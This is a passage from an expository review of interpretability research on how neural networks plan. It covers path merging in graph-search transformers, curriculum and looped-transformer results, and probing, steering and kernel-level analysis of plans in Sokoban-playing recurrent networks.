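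3. Make the same changes in the earlier layers. Mark the operations that affect either the answer or an important operation in the last layer.
4. Find out what each important operation depends on. Replace one node's name with an unused name, or blank out the information about one position in the list, and check whether the two positions involved still match as well as before.
5. Work forward from the first layer, where each position contains only its own name and place. An operation is explainable if its two positions already contain everything it depends on. The receiving position then contains the combined information. At the end, drop every operation without an explainable route to the answer.

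The method takes a lot of computation. With six layers and 128 input positions, the model has about 98,000 attention weights per input, and testing them takes many runs.

The researchers then kept only two kinds of the remaining operations, those that merge two sets of connected nodes and those that copy from nodes reachable from the start or the goal. An input counts as "explained" if, for every node on the path from the start to the goal, an unbroken sequence of merges carries information from that node's position in the first layer to the last position in the last layer.

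They applied this rule to 2,000 inputs, 100 for each lookahead and 100 from the naïve distribution. The table compares the share of explained inputs with the accuracy of the same networks.

| Training data | Measure | Lookahead 4 | 5 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, up to 20 | Correct | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| | Explained | 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% | 98% | 92% |
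| Balanced, up to 12 | Correct | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 67% | 50% |
| | Explained | 99% | 98% | 99% | 97% | 92% | 84% |
| Naïve | Correct | 93% | 26% | 40% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| | Explained | 97% | 88% | 59% | 44% | 45% | 67% |
| None (random weights) | Explained | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the network with random weights, the share was 5% at lookahead 1 and on naïve graphs, and zero everywhere else. The rule therefore doesn't find merging in every transformer of this size.

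### Path merging on the example graph

Saparov and colleagues call the algorithm path merging. For each node, the network stores a set containing either the nodes that can be reached from it or the nodes that can reach it. In each layer, the network copies the set of a node at the boundary of this set and combines the two. Brinkmann and colleagues also use the name path merging, but for joining a register's chain to the main one.

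The network trained on the full balanced distribution appears to use the second, backward version. On 100 graphs with a lookahead of 9, each node on the correct path mostly copied from the node one step before it in layers 1 and 2, two steps before it in layer 3, and four steps before it in layer 4. If each node's set starts with only the node itself, the set reaches back 1 step after layer 1, 2 after layer 2, 4 after layer 3 and 8 after layer 4. The original example graph would give the following sets.

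| Node | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | S, A | S, A | S, A |
| B | A, B | S, A, B | S, A, B |
| C | B, C | A, B, C | S, A, B, C |
| G | C, G | B, C, G | S, A, B, C, G |
| D | S, D | S, D | S, D |
| E | D, E | S, D, E | S, D, E |
| F | E, F | D, E, F | S, D, E, F |

In layer 3, for example, G copies the set at B, which is two steps back. G's set now contains A but not D, so A is the right move, and a later layer must move this information to the last position. Backward chaining also needs three rounds to get from G to A. Path merging is faster only on longer paths.

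Path merging builds sets at all nodes at once, including those on the dead end, while breadth-first search uses a queue and works outward from a single start. The contents of path merging's sets don't depend on which nodes are the start and the goal. Patching these sets from a run with goal F into a run with goal G should therefore have no effect, whereas patching the chain in Brinkmann and colleagues' network should change the move.

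Path merging is much more like reachability doubling, but each merge combines only two sets, whereas doubling combines each set with the sets of all its members. The trained networks also don't always make maximal merges, which Saparov and colleagues define as those that combine the largest sets at that layer. In the network trained on the full balanced distribution, between 69% and 86% of merges were maximal, depending on the lookahead. The others could occur because a node appears in the input once for each of its edges, and these copies may hold sets of different sizes.

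The direction of search was less clear in the network trained up to lookahead 12. Most merges in layers 1 and 4 ran backward, and most in layers 2 and 3 ran forward. Saparov and colleagues suggest that the direction may depend on the random starting weights, although the two networks also had different training data.

### What an explained input leaves open

The rule for explained inputs requires only that information about the correct path reaches the last position through merges, so an input can count as explained even when the network then chooses the wrong move. At lookahead 5, the network trained on naïve graphs was right only 26% of the time, but 88% of inputs counted as explained. The network trained up to lookahead 12 still did well at 13 and 14, but its accuracy fell to 50% at 19. A graph of 41 nodes has room for only two branches of that length, so 50% is no better than guessing,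 yet 84% of inputs counted as explained.

Saparov and colleagues attribute the failure beyond lookahead 14 to merges that aren't maximal. The network had more layers than it needed for its training graphs, so training didn't require it to learn the most efficient merges. This is plausible, but at lookahead 19 the share of maximal merges was 78% in the network that failed and 86% in the one that succeeded. This 8-point gap doesn't obviously explain why one network did no better than guessing and the other reached 98% accuracy.

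Another problem is that the analysis discards operations outside the two categories. Sorting operations this way assumes an algorithm, even though the reconstruction doesn't. If the network also used a heuristic, such as one based on how many edges a node has, the operations behind it could be discarded and the input would still count as explained. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may use other algorithms or heuristics at the same time on some inputs. The comparison with random weights can't rule this out, because an untrained network has learned neither path merging nor a heuristic.

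The method's interventions show what each attention operation depends on, but they don't test whether the network makes the mistakes expected from path merging. To test this on the example graph, a researcher could replace the set stored at G after layer 3 with the one stored at F. A network that relies on path merging should then move to D.

### Token merging

Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, looked for a mechanism that transformers share across several graph tasks, including finding paths and triangles. In circuit tracing, researchers train transcoders, which substitute for parts of the network and have units that are easier to interpret, and follow how these units contribute to an answer. In one path-finding example, the correct path was 4 → 5 → 7, and the five-layer network combined the edges 4 → 5 and 5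 → 7 before it output 5. This process, which Dai and colleagues call token merging, mostly occurred in the first two layers when the graph had 40% of all possible edges, and relied more on the third layer when it had 60%.

Token merging is a much less specific description than path merging. A network would have to combine these two edges whether it searched forward, searched backward or merged sets, so the finding doesn't favour any of these algorithms. The evidence is also limited to traces and counts, with no swaps to test what the merged information does.

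The study also found that the networks partly memorised the one large graph whose small pieces served as training examples. With a ten-node graph, a network learned to find paths through the whole graph from only a start and an end before it learned to stay within the edges listed in its input. With 50 nodes, a network sometimes used edges that existed in the large graph but not in the piece it had been given. Brinkmann and colleagues and Saparov and colleagues avoided this problem by generating a new random graph for each example.

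### Larger graphs and written steps

In a 2024 study, Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on balanced graphs of different sizes, with 14 random sets of starting weights for each size. After 236 million examples, the share of networks that had learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. They then limited the graphs to 31 nodes and varied the networks from 0.9 to 60.4 million parameters. Larger networks reached an early plateau sooner, but network size had no clear relationship to the number of examples needed to solve the task. The same difficulty appeared in networks where each position attends only to earlier ones, as in most language models, and in networks given the graph as sentences, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

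Letting the network search step by step helped only partly. In one version, the input contained the graph and the beginning of a depth-first search, and the network had to predict the next node. Three layers were enough to learn this for all the graph sizes tested, which fits Ma and Sojoudi's proof that two layers can be sufficient. But learning became harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more total computation to train. The training data also had to include long backtracking steps. Inserting random blanks between the visited nodes helped the network learn to backtrack over greater distances.

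A second version, called selection-inference, divided each step into two. The network first selected a visited node that still had an unvisited child, then named one of that node's unvisited children. On large graphs it did well at selecting a node but poorly at naming the child, and larger networks again didn't help. This is surprising, because naming a child only requires finding one edge from the given node and checking that the child hasn't been visited.

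Saparov and colleagues concluded that making transformers larger would probably not lead to robust search under standard training. They suggested looped transformers and curricula that start with easy problems as possible remedies, and later studies have examined both.

### Why training can fail

The training method may be one cause of the difficulty. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) studies star graphs in which a network has to write the whole arm that leads to the goal. In standard training, the network sees the correct earlier nodes when it predicts the next one, so it can find every node after the first by looking up a single edge. Only the first node requires search. Networks that see only earlier positions learn the lookup but guess the first node, so with five arms they are right about a fifth of the time.

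Frydenlund showed that small changes make the task learnable. Hiding or replacing some earlier nodes during training forces the network to follow several edges at once, which is part of the search it needs for the first node. Training the network to rank all the remaining nodes of the arm also works. But these changes became less effective as the arms grew longer or more numerous, in line with what Saparov and colleagues found for larger graphs.

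This may explain why Brinkmann and colleagues' network learned backward chaining from ordinary training. A path through a random tree usually passes several branching points, and choosing the right branch near the goal requires only a short chain. The network could first learn to climb one or two steps from the goal and add more later. A star graph has only one branching point, so there is no easier case to learn first.

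### Looped transformers and curricula

A looped transformer applies the same layer repeatedly, so it can run for longer on harder problems. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified version that decides which nodes of an undirected graph are connected. As in the networks of Ye and colleagues, each pass triples the distance covered. The researchers trained a layer with three passes on chains of four nodes. With six passes, it gave perfect answers for chains of 16 nodes, but it failed with fewer or more passes.

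The formula for the hidden state after t passes shows why more passes can do harm:

H_t = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) × (P^(3^t) − E)

P is a table of the graph's edges, scaled so that each row adds up to 1, and E is a table of the same size whose entries are all equal. Raising P to the power 3^t spreads information over 3^t steps. If γ were 1, H_t would equal this power, and additional passes would do no harm. But training usually sets γ slightly below 1, because this reduces the errors that remain after the last training pass. If the factor in front of the bracket is 0.9 after three passes, when its exponent is 13, it falls to about 0.05 after six passes, when the exponent is 364, and to about 0.0001 after seven. The table is then almost uniform, so all nodes appear to be connected. Training with more passes brings γ closer to 1 and widens the range in which additional passes help.

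Curricula have produced larger gains. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) taught pretrained language models to name the next step of a proof without writing any intermediate steps, a task equivalent to finding a path through a graph. Whenever the model's accuracy reached 98%, they raised the maximum lookahead by 8 and increased the number of different names in the problems. With this curriculum, Qwen3-0.6B reached 98% accuracy on problems with lookaheads of up to 256. With the same amount of compute but all difficulties mixed from the start, it reached only 45%. When the curriculum raised the lookahead by 64 at a time, the model did not get past 128.

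These results limit the earlier finding that larger models do no better. Progress slowed during training, and Huang and colleagues fitted a curve to estimate the lookahead at which each model would stop improving. The estimates were 51 for Pythia models with 410 million parameters, 82 for 1.4 billion and 235 for 2.8 billion. Pretraining also helped, since with the same compute the 1.4-billion-parameter model reached a lookahead of 63 from its pretrained weights and 23 from random ones. Saparov and colleagues had trained much smaller networks from scratch without a curriculum, so their finding may still hold under those conditions.

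The hardest problems in the curriculum consist of only two chains that share a starting point. They lack the extra connections of the balanced distribution, so a lookahead of 256 here isn't directly comparable with a lookahead of 20 there. The results also measure only the models' answers, so they don't identify an algorithm. Qwen3-0.6B has far fewer than 256 layers, so it can't search these chains one step per layer, even from both ends. It may join separate chains, as registers do, merge sets at every node, or use some regularity in problems with two chains. Repeating the five-step reconstruction on such a model would take a great deal of computation, because the number of attention weights to test grows with the square of the input's length.

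## Plans decoded from Sokoban networks while they form

The transformers trained on graph search find their answer in a single pass. Networks that play the puzzle Sokoban make dozens of moves on each problem, and some carry their activations from one move to the next. Researchers can therefore decode a plan before the network acts on it and track how it changes.

### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled warehouse. The usual research version has an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes and four targets. The player moves up, down, left or right and pushes a box by walking into it, but can't pull a box or push two at once. A box in a corner therefore stays there, so a single bad push can make a level unsolvable.

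Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks on 900,000 such levels by reinforcement learning. The reward was 10 for solving a level and 1 for each box pushed onto a target, with a small penalty for every move. The training was model-free, meaning the networks had no simulator of the game to try out moves in.

The main design is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) network. Its most successful version has three recurrent convolutional layers and runs them all three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. Every layer stores a few dozen numbers for each square of the board and carries them over to the next tick and the next move. The top layer feeds its output back into the bottom layer. Each layer also receives averages and maxima over the whole board, so some information can travel further than the one square per layer that the convolutions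 allow.

The DRC network solved 99% of new Sokoban levels, while a value iteration network, which has the Bellman update built in, solved 56%. The two did almost equally well at finding paths through grids with obstacles (99% and 97%). A likely reason for the gap in Sokoban is that the state includes the position of every box, so one value per square isn't enough, whereas in a simple maze the state is just the player's square.

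Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, including whether a network performs better with extra computation time. When they forced the trained network to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A search algorithm would benefit from the extra time, but so might a set of learned rules of thumb that takes several ticks to settle.

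### Reading a plan from each square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC network that solves 97.3% of new levels. They count a network as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and is influenced by them when it acts. They guessed that the network stores its plan as two facts about each square of the board:

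- the direction from which the player will next step onto the square;
- the direction in which the player will next push a box off the square.

Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right, and "never" if the event won't happen again before the level ends. The correct values depend on what the network does later, so the researchers can assign them only after the level ends. A probe that decodes these values from earlier activations is therefore predicting the network's later behavior.

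A 1×1 linear probe receives only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square it classifies, and a 3×3 linear probe also receives those of the eight surrounding squares. As a baseline, the researchers trained the same probes on the raw board. A probe that always predicted "never" would be right for most squares, so they scored the probes by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five values and gives rare values as much weight as common ones.

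| Fact about the square | Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's arrival | 1×1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| | 3×3 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push | 1×1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| | 3×3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The probes did far better on the activations than on the board, so the activations contain information about the network's future moves that a linear probe can't extract from the board alone. Adding the neighbouring squares helped the baseline much more than the probes on the activations, which suggests that the network stores information about each square at that square's position.

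Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves, such as left, left, up, right. Probes with access to a whole layer predicted the moves one to ten steps ahead only modestly better than probes on the raw board. The plan seems to be a map of routes that doesn't specify when the player will follow each one.

### How the decoded plans grow

Reading every square at once gives a map of arrows, which usually join into routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues decoded this map from one tick or move to the next in handcrafted levels, and repeatedly saw routes grow forward from a box or backward from a target. In one level, a route from the bottom-right box lengthens until it connects with a piece leading to the top-right target. Routes for different boxes often lengthen during the same tick.

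Routes that won't work tend to disappear from the decoded plan. In one level, the plan first sends a box down a corridor, the shortest way to its target. But the box would block the corridor, and the player could no longer reach another box or get behind this one to push it further. Within a few ticks, a longer route replaces it. In another level, the plan sends two boxes to the same target for the first three ticks. One of them can't reach any other target, and over the next two ticks the other box's route shifts to a different target.

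The network also formed connected routes in levels unlike any in its training, such as levels with six boxes or no player. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the network replaced it with a new one. When they opened a shorter route by removing a wall, the plan changed in three of their five examples.

To measure the improvement over many levels, the researchers forced the network to stand still for the first five steps, or 15 ticks, of each of 1,000 levels. Over these ticks, the plans decoded from all three layers predicted the network's later moves more and more accurately. The network acquired this ability early in training, at about the same time as it began to solve more levels when given thinking time.

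In another experiment, the network needed more thinking time when its plan had to cover a longer distance. Each level has a corridor with a box and a target at the far end. A second target lies on the corridor's entrance square, with a second box beside it. Pushing this second box onto the nearby target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. The network solved at least half of the levels without any thinking time when the corridor was two squares long. It needed three thinking steps to reach that rate at 14 squares, and one or two at intermediate lengths. During these steps, the player's decoded path grew back from the far end, and the planned first push changed once the path reached the entrance. The steady increase in thinking time fits a path that lengthens by a fixed amount per tick. It is evidence against reachability doubling, in which the last few squares would take hardly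 any extra time.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC network and also found that its plans became longer and more accurate with thinking time. Although every step costs reward, the network sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, usually at the start of a level. Its plans were less accurate at the start of these circles (an F1 score of 51%) than at comparable moments elsewhere (68%). Forcing the network to stand still for six steps eliminated about 75% of the early circles, so most of them probably serve as thinking time.

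### Steering the network by editing its plan

Bush and colleagues edited the decoded routes to test whether the network uses them. They designed 25 levels in which the player can take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 25 in which it can push the last box to a target along a short or a long route. They rotated and reflected these levels to get 200 of each type.

The network normally takes the short route. To steer it onto the long route, the researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at the squares of the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the first square of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried adding random vectors of similar size.

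| Edited route | Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The clearest result for boxes is in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked. Elsewhere the success rates of random vectors varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some must have steered the network fairly often. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan switched to the long route after the edit. This makes it less likely that the added vectors only pushed the network towards a particular next move.

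A second set of 200 levels contained the same trap as the corridor levels, and the network solved none of them without thinking time. If the network normally avoids the trap by growing a path back from the far end to the entrance, adding the last piece of this path by hand should have the same effect as thinking time. The researchers edited only the entrance square, marking it as one the player would step onto, and the network then solved levels it had failed before. This edit was highly successful in the second layer. Editing the box's route in the second layer worked no better than random vectors, but in the third layer, editing the box's route worked much better than editing the player's path. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its routes either in the second layer or between the second and third layers.

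Steering is harder in ordinary levels. Taufeeque and colleagues tried it in 24,000 situations from the hardest set. Changing a box's direction had the intended effect 49.3% of the time, and changing the player's direction only 7.1%. Many of the edits to boxes would have led to an obvious dead end, and the network tended not to follow these. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the rates rose to 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the player.

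The low figures for the player need not contradict the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues found. Their levels offered two paths to the same boxes, so editing the player's path did not conflict with the box routes. In an ordinary level, the box routes largely determine where the player has to go.

### Is it bidirectional search?

Bush and colleagues conclude that the network's algorithm resembles parallelized bidirectional search. Most of the steering results can't test this, because they show only that the plan affects the moves. The trap experiment is the most relevant, since it supplies an intermediate result of a backward search, but it doesn't test growth from the boxes. The main evidence for the conclusion is therefore the growth patterns, which *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, the first author's summary of the work, describes as qualitative. The paper illustrates each pattern with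 five handcrafted levels and doesn't count how often it occurs.

Different procedures would build a plan in different orders. In a corridor of seven squares with a box on square 1 and a target on square 7, the finished plan has a right arrow on squares 1 to 6. The table lists the squares with an arrow after each round. For value iteration, it also gives the values, assuming a reward of 1 for reaching the target and the training discount of 0.97.

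| Procedure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward from the box | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Backward from the target | 6 | 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| From both ends | 1, 6 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1 to 6 |
| Value iteration | 6 (value 1) | 5 (0.97), 6 (1) | 4 (0.94), 5 (0.97), 6 (1) |

Value iteration would have assigned each square a number, highest next to the target, and the box's own square would have received its arrow last, in the sixth round. Value iteration would therefore also produce a plan that grows backward from a target, but growth forward from a box is evidence against it, because there are no values near the box to guide the route until they have spread that far. However, a network that chose the first few pushes from the rough direction of the target, and worked backward for the rest, would also produce both patterns.

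Even if the patterns are typical, they match textbook bidirectional search only loosely. The textbook algorithm would keep two frontiers of Sokoban states, each state being a complete arrangement of boxes and player, whereas the decoded plans contain routes across squares for individual boxes. The plans also lack a frontier, partly because the probes were trained to predict what the network would eventually do, with one direction per square, so any alternatives it evaluated and discarded show up only as temporary errors. To look for a frontier, researchers could train probes to predict which squares a box could reach in a given number of pushes, whether or not the network later pushes it there.

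Taufeeque and colleagues define search more strictly, as considering several plans, predicting how well each would turn out and choosing the best. They found no values for individual plans and conclude, with low confidence, that their network doesn't search in this sense. A probe on a whole layer predicted the network's estimate of its future reward almost perfectly, but this may only reflect the length of the planned route, since every step carries the same penalty. Probes on single squares explained 41% to 79% of the variation in the same estimate, but the researchers saw no sign that these probes were detecting the values of different plans.

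These probes tested for the value of the whole level, so they don't rule out a separate value for having a box on each square, which value iteration over squares would store. Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the thinking time each level needed with the number of states A* expands to solve it, and found only a weak relationship. They note that the network could still be searching with a different heuristic.

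The disagreement matters for whether the network counts as an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires a search guided by an explicit objective. The revised routes suggest that the network detects when a plan won't work, but it might do this with local rules, such as deleting an arrow if the player can't get behind the box. Neither study decoded a score by which the network compares plans. Reading the weights shows more directly how a plan spreads, and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026) does this for part of a Sokoban network.

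### A network without recurrence and a different game

Bush and colleagues repeated their analysis on a ResNet, here a convolutional network with 24 blocks of layers that carries nothing over from one move to the next. The probes were most accurate for box routes at around the tenth block and for the player's path at around the sixteenth, so the network may plan the box routes first and then the player's moves. In four example levels, the routes developed from block to block much as they do from tick to tick in the DRC network, but only two of the four plans succeeded by the tenth block. Steering worked very well in the first block, even though the probes were more accurate in later ones. Bush and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

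Taufeeque and colleagues also decoded long-term plans from a ResNet. These plans did not improve from one move to the next, because the ResNet recomputes them at every move. A network without recurrence can therefore form a plan, but it can't carry an unfinished plan over to the next move.

The results were different in Mini PacMan, a game in which the player eats food in a maze while being chased by ghosts, which it can eat for a short time after swallowing a pill. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC network on the game and first probed for the direction of the player's next arrival at each square, but found little. After some experimentation, they found that probes could read which squares the player would visit within the next 16 steps. The decoded paths often led to a pill or an edible ghost, and large parts of them changed as the game went on. Slides for a talk that shares the paper's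 title, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as forward-facing planning with a changing horizon.

The evidence for Mini PacMan is weaker than for Sokoban. The researchers settled on the 16-step limit by trial and error, think it only approximates what the network represents, and report no steering experiments. If the result holds, the same architecture learned to plan forward in Mini PacMan but both forward and backward in Sokoban. The games may explain the difference, because Sokoban has boxes to search forward from and fixed targets to search backward from, whereas in Mini PacMan the best place to go keeps changing.

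## Plan propagation read from the weights of a Sokoban network

Bush and colleagues decoded plans from a DRC network and found that routes seemed to grow from both boxes and targets. Probes can show such a plan at each tick, but the rule for updating it is in the network's weights. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of this rule for the DRC network that their group had trained for its 2024 study. The work later appeared at a 2026 conference as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

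### Path channels

Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is the map of the board formed by taking one of these numbers at every square, so the network has 96 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all the channels and sorted them by what a strong activation on a square seems to mean.

| Group | Channels | Meaning of a strong activation |
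|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The player will push a box from this square in the channel's direction |
| Player movement | 10 | The player will move from this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions from the groups above |
| Next action, local | 4 | The player, standing here, will move in the channel's direction next |
| Next action, pooled | 4 | The same fact, copied to the whole board |
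| Entities | 8 | Mostly the location of a target, sometimes of a box or the player |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

They call the first three groups, 59 channels in all, path channels. These channels encode the plan as a set of arrows. Each arrow is an activation on a particular square in the channel for a particular direction.

One set of arrows isn't enough when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The network therefore has short-term channels, which accurately predict pushes up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term channels, which do so up to about 50. Suppose the first box will leave a square to the right and the second will later leave it downward. The short-term channel for "right" suppresses the short-term channel for "down" on that square, while a long-term channel stores the second push. Once the first box is gone, the suppression ends and the second push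 moves into the short-term channel for "down".

To test whether the path channels carry the plan from one move to the next, the researchers erased their history. At each step, they replaced the channels' activations with those the network computes from only the previous picture of the board, starting with an empty memory. The channels then held only what one step of computation can produce. On levels of medium difficulty, the solve rate fell by 57.6% when all 59 path channels lost their history and by 10.5% when the other 37 channels did. It fell by 41.3% when 37 randomly chosen path channels lost theirs, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference. The 10.5% fall also means that some useful information persists outside the path channels.

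They then edited channels to change the player's move in 10,000 situations from ordinary levels. As in the group's earlier test with probes, an edit counted as successful if it could produce any alternative move.

| Edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Local next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box and player channels together | 88.1% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
| Player channels | 53.2% |
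| Box plan, through a probe | 82.5% |
| Player plan, through a probe | 20.7% |

The channels did only slightly better than the probes for boxes, but much better for the player. Taufeeque and colleagues say the player channels scored low because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test also included cases where it was. The near-perfect top scores are weak evidence of planning, because those channels feed almost directly into the choice of move.

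The labels are less certain than the neat groups suggest. The researchers predicted each channel's activations from the current board and the network's future moves. For box channels, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 66%, compared with 21% from the board alone. For unlabelled channels, it was 40%, compared with 16% from the board alone, so they probably also contain information about future moves, in a form nobody has yet identified.

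### How a path starts, grows and stops

The network updates its maps with convolution kernels, which are small tables of weights. Most kernels cover three squares by three, and each determines how much one channel's activations on a patch of squares add to another channel's activation at the centre of the patch.

The first arrows come from the encoder, the part of the network that processes the picture of the board. The encoder and the weights that follow it together act as a set of nine-by-nine kernels, which can detect an object up to four squares away in a straight line. The kernels for "right" place arrows on squares to the right of a box and on squares to the left of a target. A box and a target in the same row therefore each start a segment of the path between them.

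Plan extension kernels then lengthen the segments. Those that work in a straight line come in two kinds:

- A forward kernel activates "right" on a square if "right" is active on the square to its left.
- A backward kernel activates "right" on a square if "right" is active on the square to its right.

Turn kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, so a path going right can turn downward. Their weights are smaller than those of the straight kernels, so the path tends to turn only where it can't continue straight. Taufeeque and colleagues call these kernels a transition model, meaning the part of a planning program that predicts where an action leads. Pushing a box right moves it one square right, and the kernels encode this rule as a shift of one square.

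The clean patterns appear when the researchers average many kernels. They note that most individual kernels connecting one "down" channel to another do not show the ideal pattern. The account of plan extension therefore describes the combined effect of many kernels.

The encoder and the channels that mark targets stop a segment from extending through walls or past its target. They add negative activation at walls, at targets and beside boxes, which cancels the activation that would extend the segment too far.

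The network also has to turn the box routes into moves for the player. To push a box down, the player must stand one square above it, and a kernel copies arrows from a "box down" channel into a "player down" channel, shifted up one square. The player channels have their own extension kernels, which connect the player to the box. The next-action channels pick out the arrow on the player's square. After the move, the encoder detects the player and any pushed box in their new positions and deletes the arrow for the move just made.

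Each three-by-three kernel moves information by one square, but three layers run in every tick, and several of them can extend the same path. On a 20-by-20 board, segments had reached seven to ten squares from the box and the target by the fourth tick.

If a path grows by a limited distance per layer and the hidden state carries it over to the next move, a network with fewer layers should catch up over several moves. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found this pattern in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), using networks modelled on the DRC design that ran only once before each move. They applied the probes of Bush and colleagues to a two-layer and a four-layer network with about the same amount of computation per move. The four-layer network had the more complete plan at first, but the two-layer network caught up within a few moves, and the two played almost equally well.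 Anokhin and colleagues did not examine the kernels, so their result supports the claim that plans grow gradually but not the particular mechanism.

### Two equally good paths

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. The diagram shows the two routes schematically, with B for the box and T for the target.

```
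B → → ↓
↓     ↓
↓     ↓
→ → → T
```

The box's own square needs an arrow for the first push, and this arrow can point either way. The network settles on a direction during its first three steps of three ticks each.

| Tick | Step | What the box channels contain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | First | Parts of both routes, with "down" and "right" about equally strong on the box's square |
| 3 to 5 | First and second | Longer segments, some of which have turned a corner |
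| 6 | Second | "Down" has won on the box's square |
| 7 and 8 | Third | The last extensions, while the route that starts with "right" fades |

The decision at tick 6 comes from a winner-takes-all mechanism. Kernels between the short-term channels make the directions on a square suppress each other, so a small lead grows. To use invented numbers, if "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.50, and every round changes each value to 1.5 times itself minus 0.6 times the other, then after four rounds they stand at 0.53 and 0.14. The real update also applies a curve that keeps the results within a fixed range. In the trained network, "down" wins the tie because it reinforces itself slightly more than "right" does.

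When the researchers set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active, as this explanation predicts. Long-term channels don't take part in the competition, so a plan for a later push can persist while another direction is currently selected for that square.

The probes gave only one direction per square, so they could not show whether the network represents two possible routes for the same box. In this level, the channels contain both routes at once, and one eliminates the other.

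The network usually picks the shorter of two routes, but it doesn't seem to compare their lengths. To separate a route's length from how soon it connects, the researchers took a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and wrote nearly complete versions of both into the network's hidden state. When each route lacked two squares, the network chose the longer one, which had a stronger activation at the target because it approached in a straight line. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one lacked two, the network chose the shorter one. In normal play, a shorter route tends to connect first because it has fewer squares to fill, and the winner-takes-all mechanism then removes the competing routes.

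### Pruning a path that meets a wall

In another level, on a 20-by-20 board, the search runs into a dead end. The path grows backward from the target until it reaches a fork, which the researchers label D1, where it can continue upward or turn left. The straight kernels are stronger than the turn kernels, so the upward branch wins. It hits a wall at D2, turns, and hits a second wall at D3.

At D3 the wall produces a strong negative activation. The kernels that extended the path spread it back towards D2 and D1, which weakens the arrows on the failed branch. Once these arrows are weak enough, they no longer suppress the other branch at D1, which grows until it meets the segment coming from the box.

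The researchers tested this explanation by making the negative activations around D3 positive. The network then kept the failed branch and drew a route through the wall. They repeated the test on 512 levels, in situations where an arrow had lost more than half its strength in one step after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower figure to other sources of negative activation in the short-term channels, such as rules for avoiding unsolvable positions and competition between directions. This is plausible, but they did not test it by excluding those cases.

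### Repairing the network on larger boards

The best test of the account may be a case where it helped to diagnose and repair a failure. The network trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, counting the outer walls. In its 2024 study, the group found that the network solved some larger levels but failed on others that looked just as simple. For example, it solved a zig-zag of corridors only up to 15 by 15 squares. It solved the level with the dead end at 20 by 20, but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40.

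This happened because activations in the box channels faded as the paths grew longer, and on a large board the segments died out before they met. The researchers tried to fix this with weight steering, which means multiplying chosen weights by a constant. Multiplying the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zags up to 25 by 25 and the dead-end level up to 40 by 40. A factor of 1.4 was too high for the 40-by-40 level, where the plan got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere became chaotic.

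The repair supports the claim that plans spread step by step through these weights. However, the researchers scaled all the kernels that update the hidden state, including those of channels they could not label, so the evidence is not specific to the labelled channels. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels did not work as well, though one might expect it to be enough if the labelled channels alone spread the plans.

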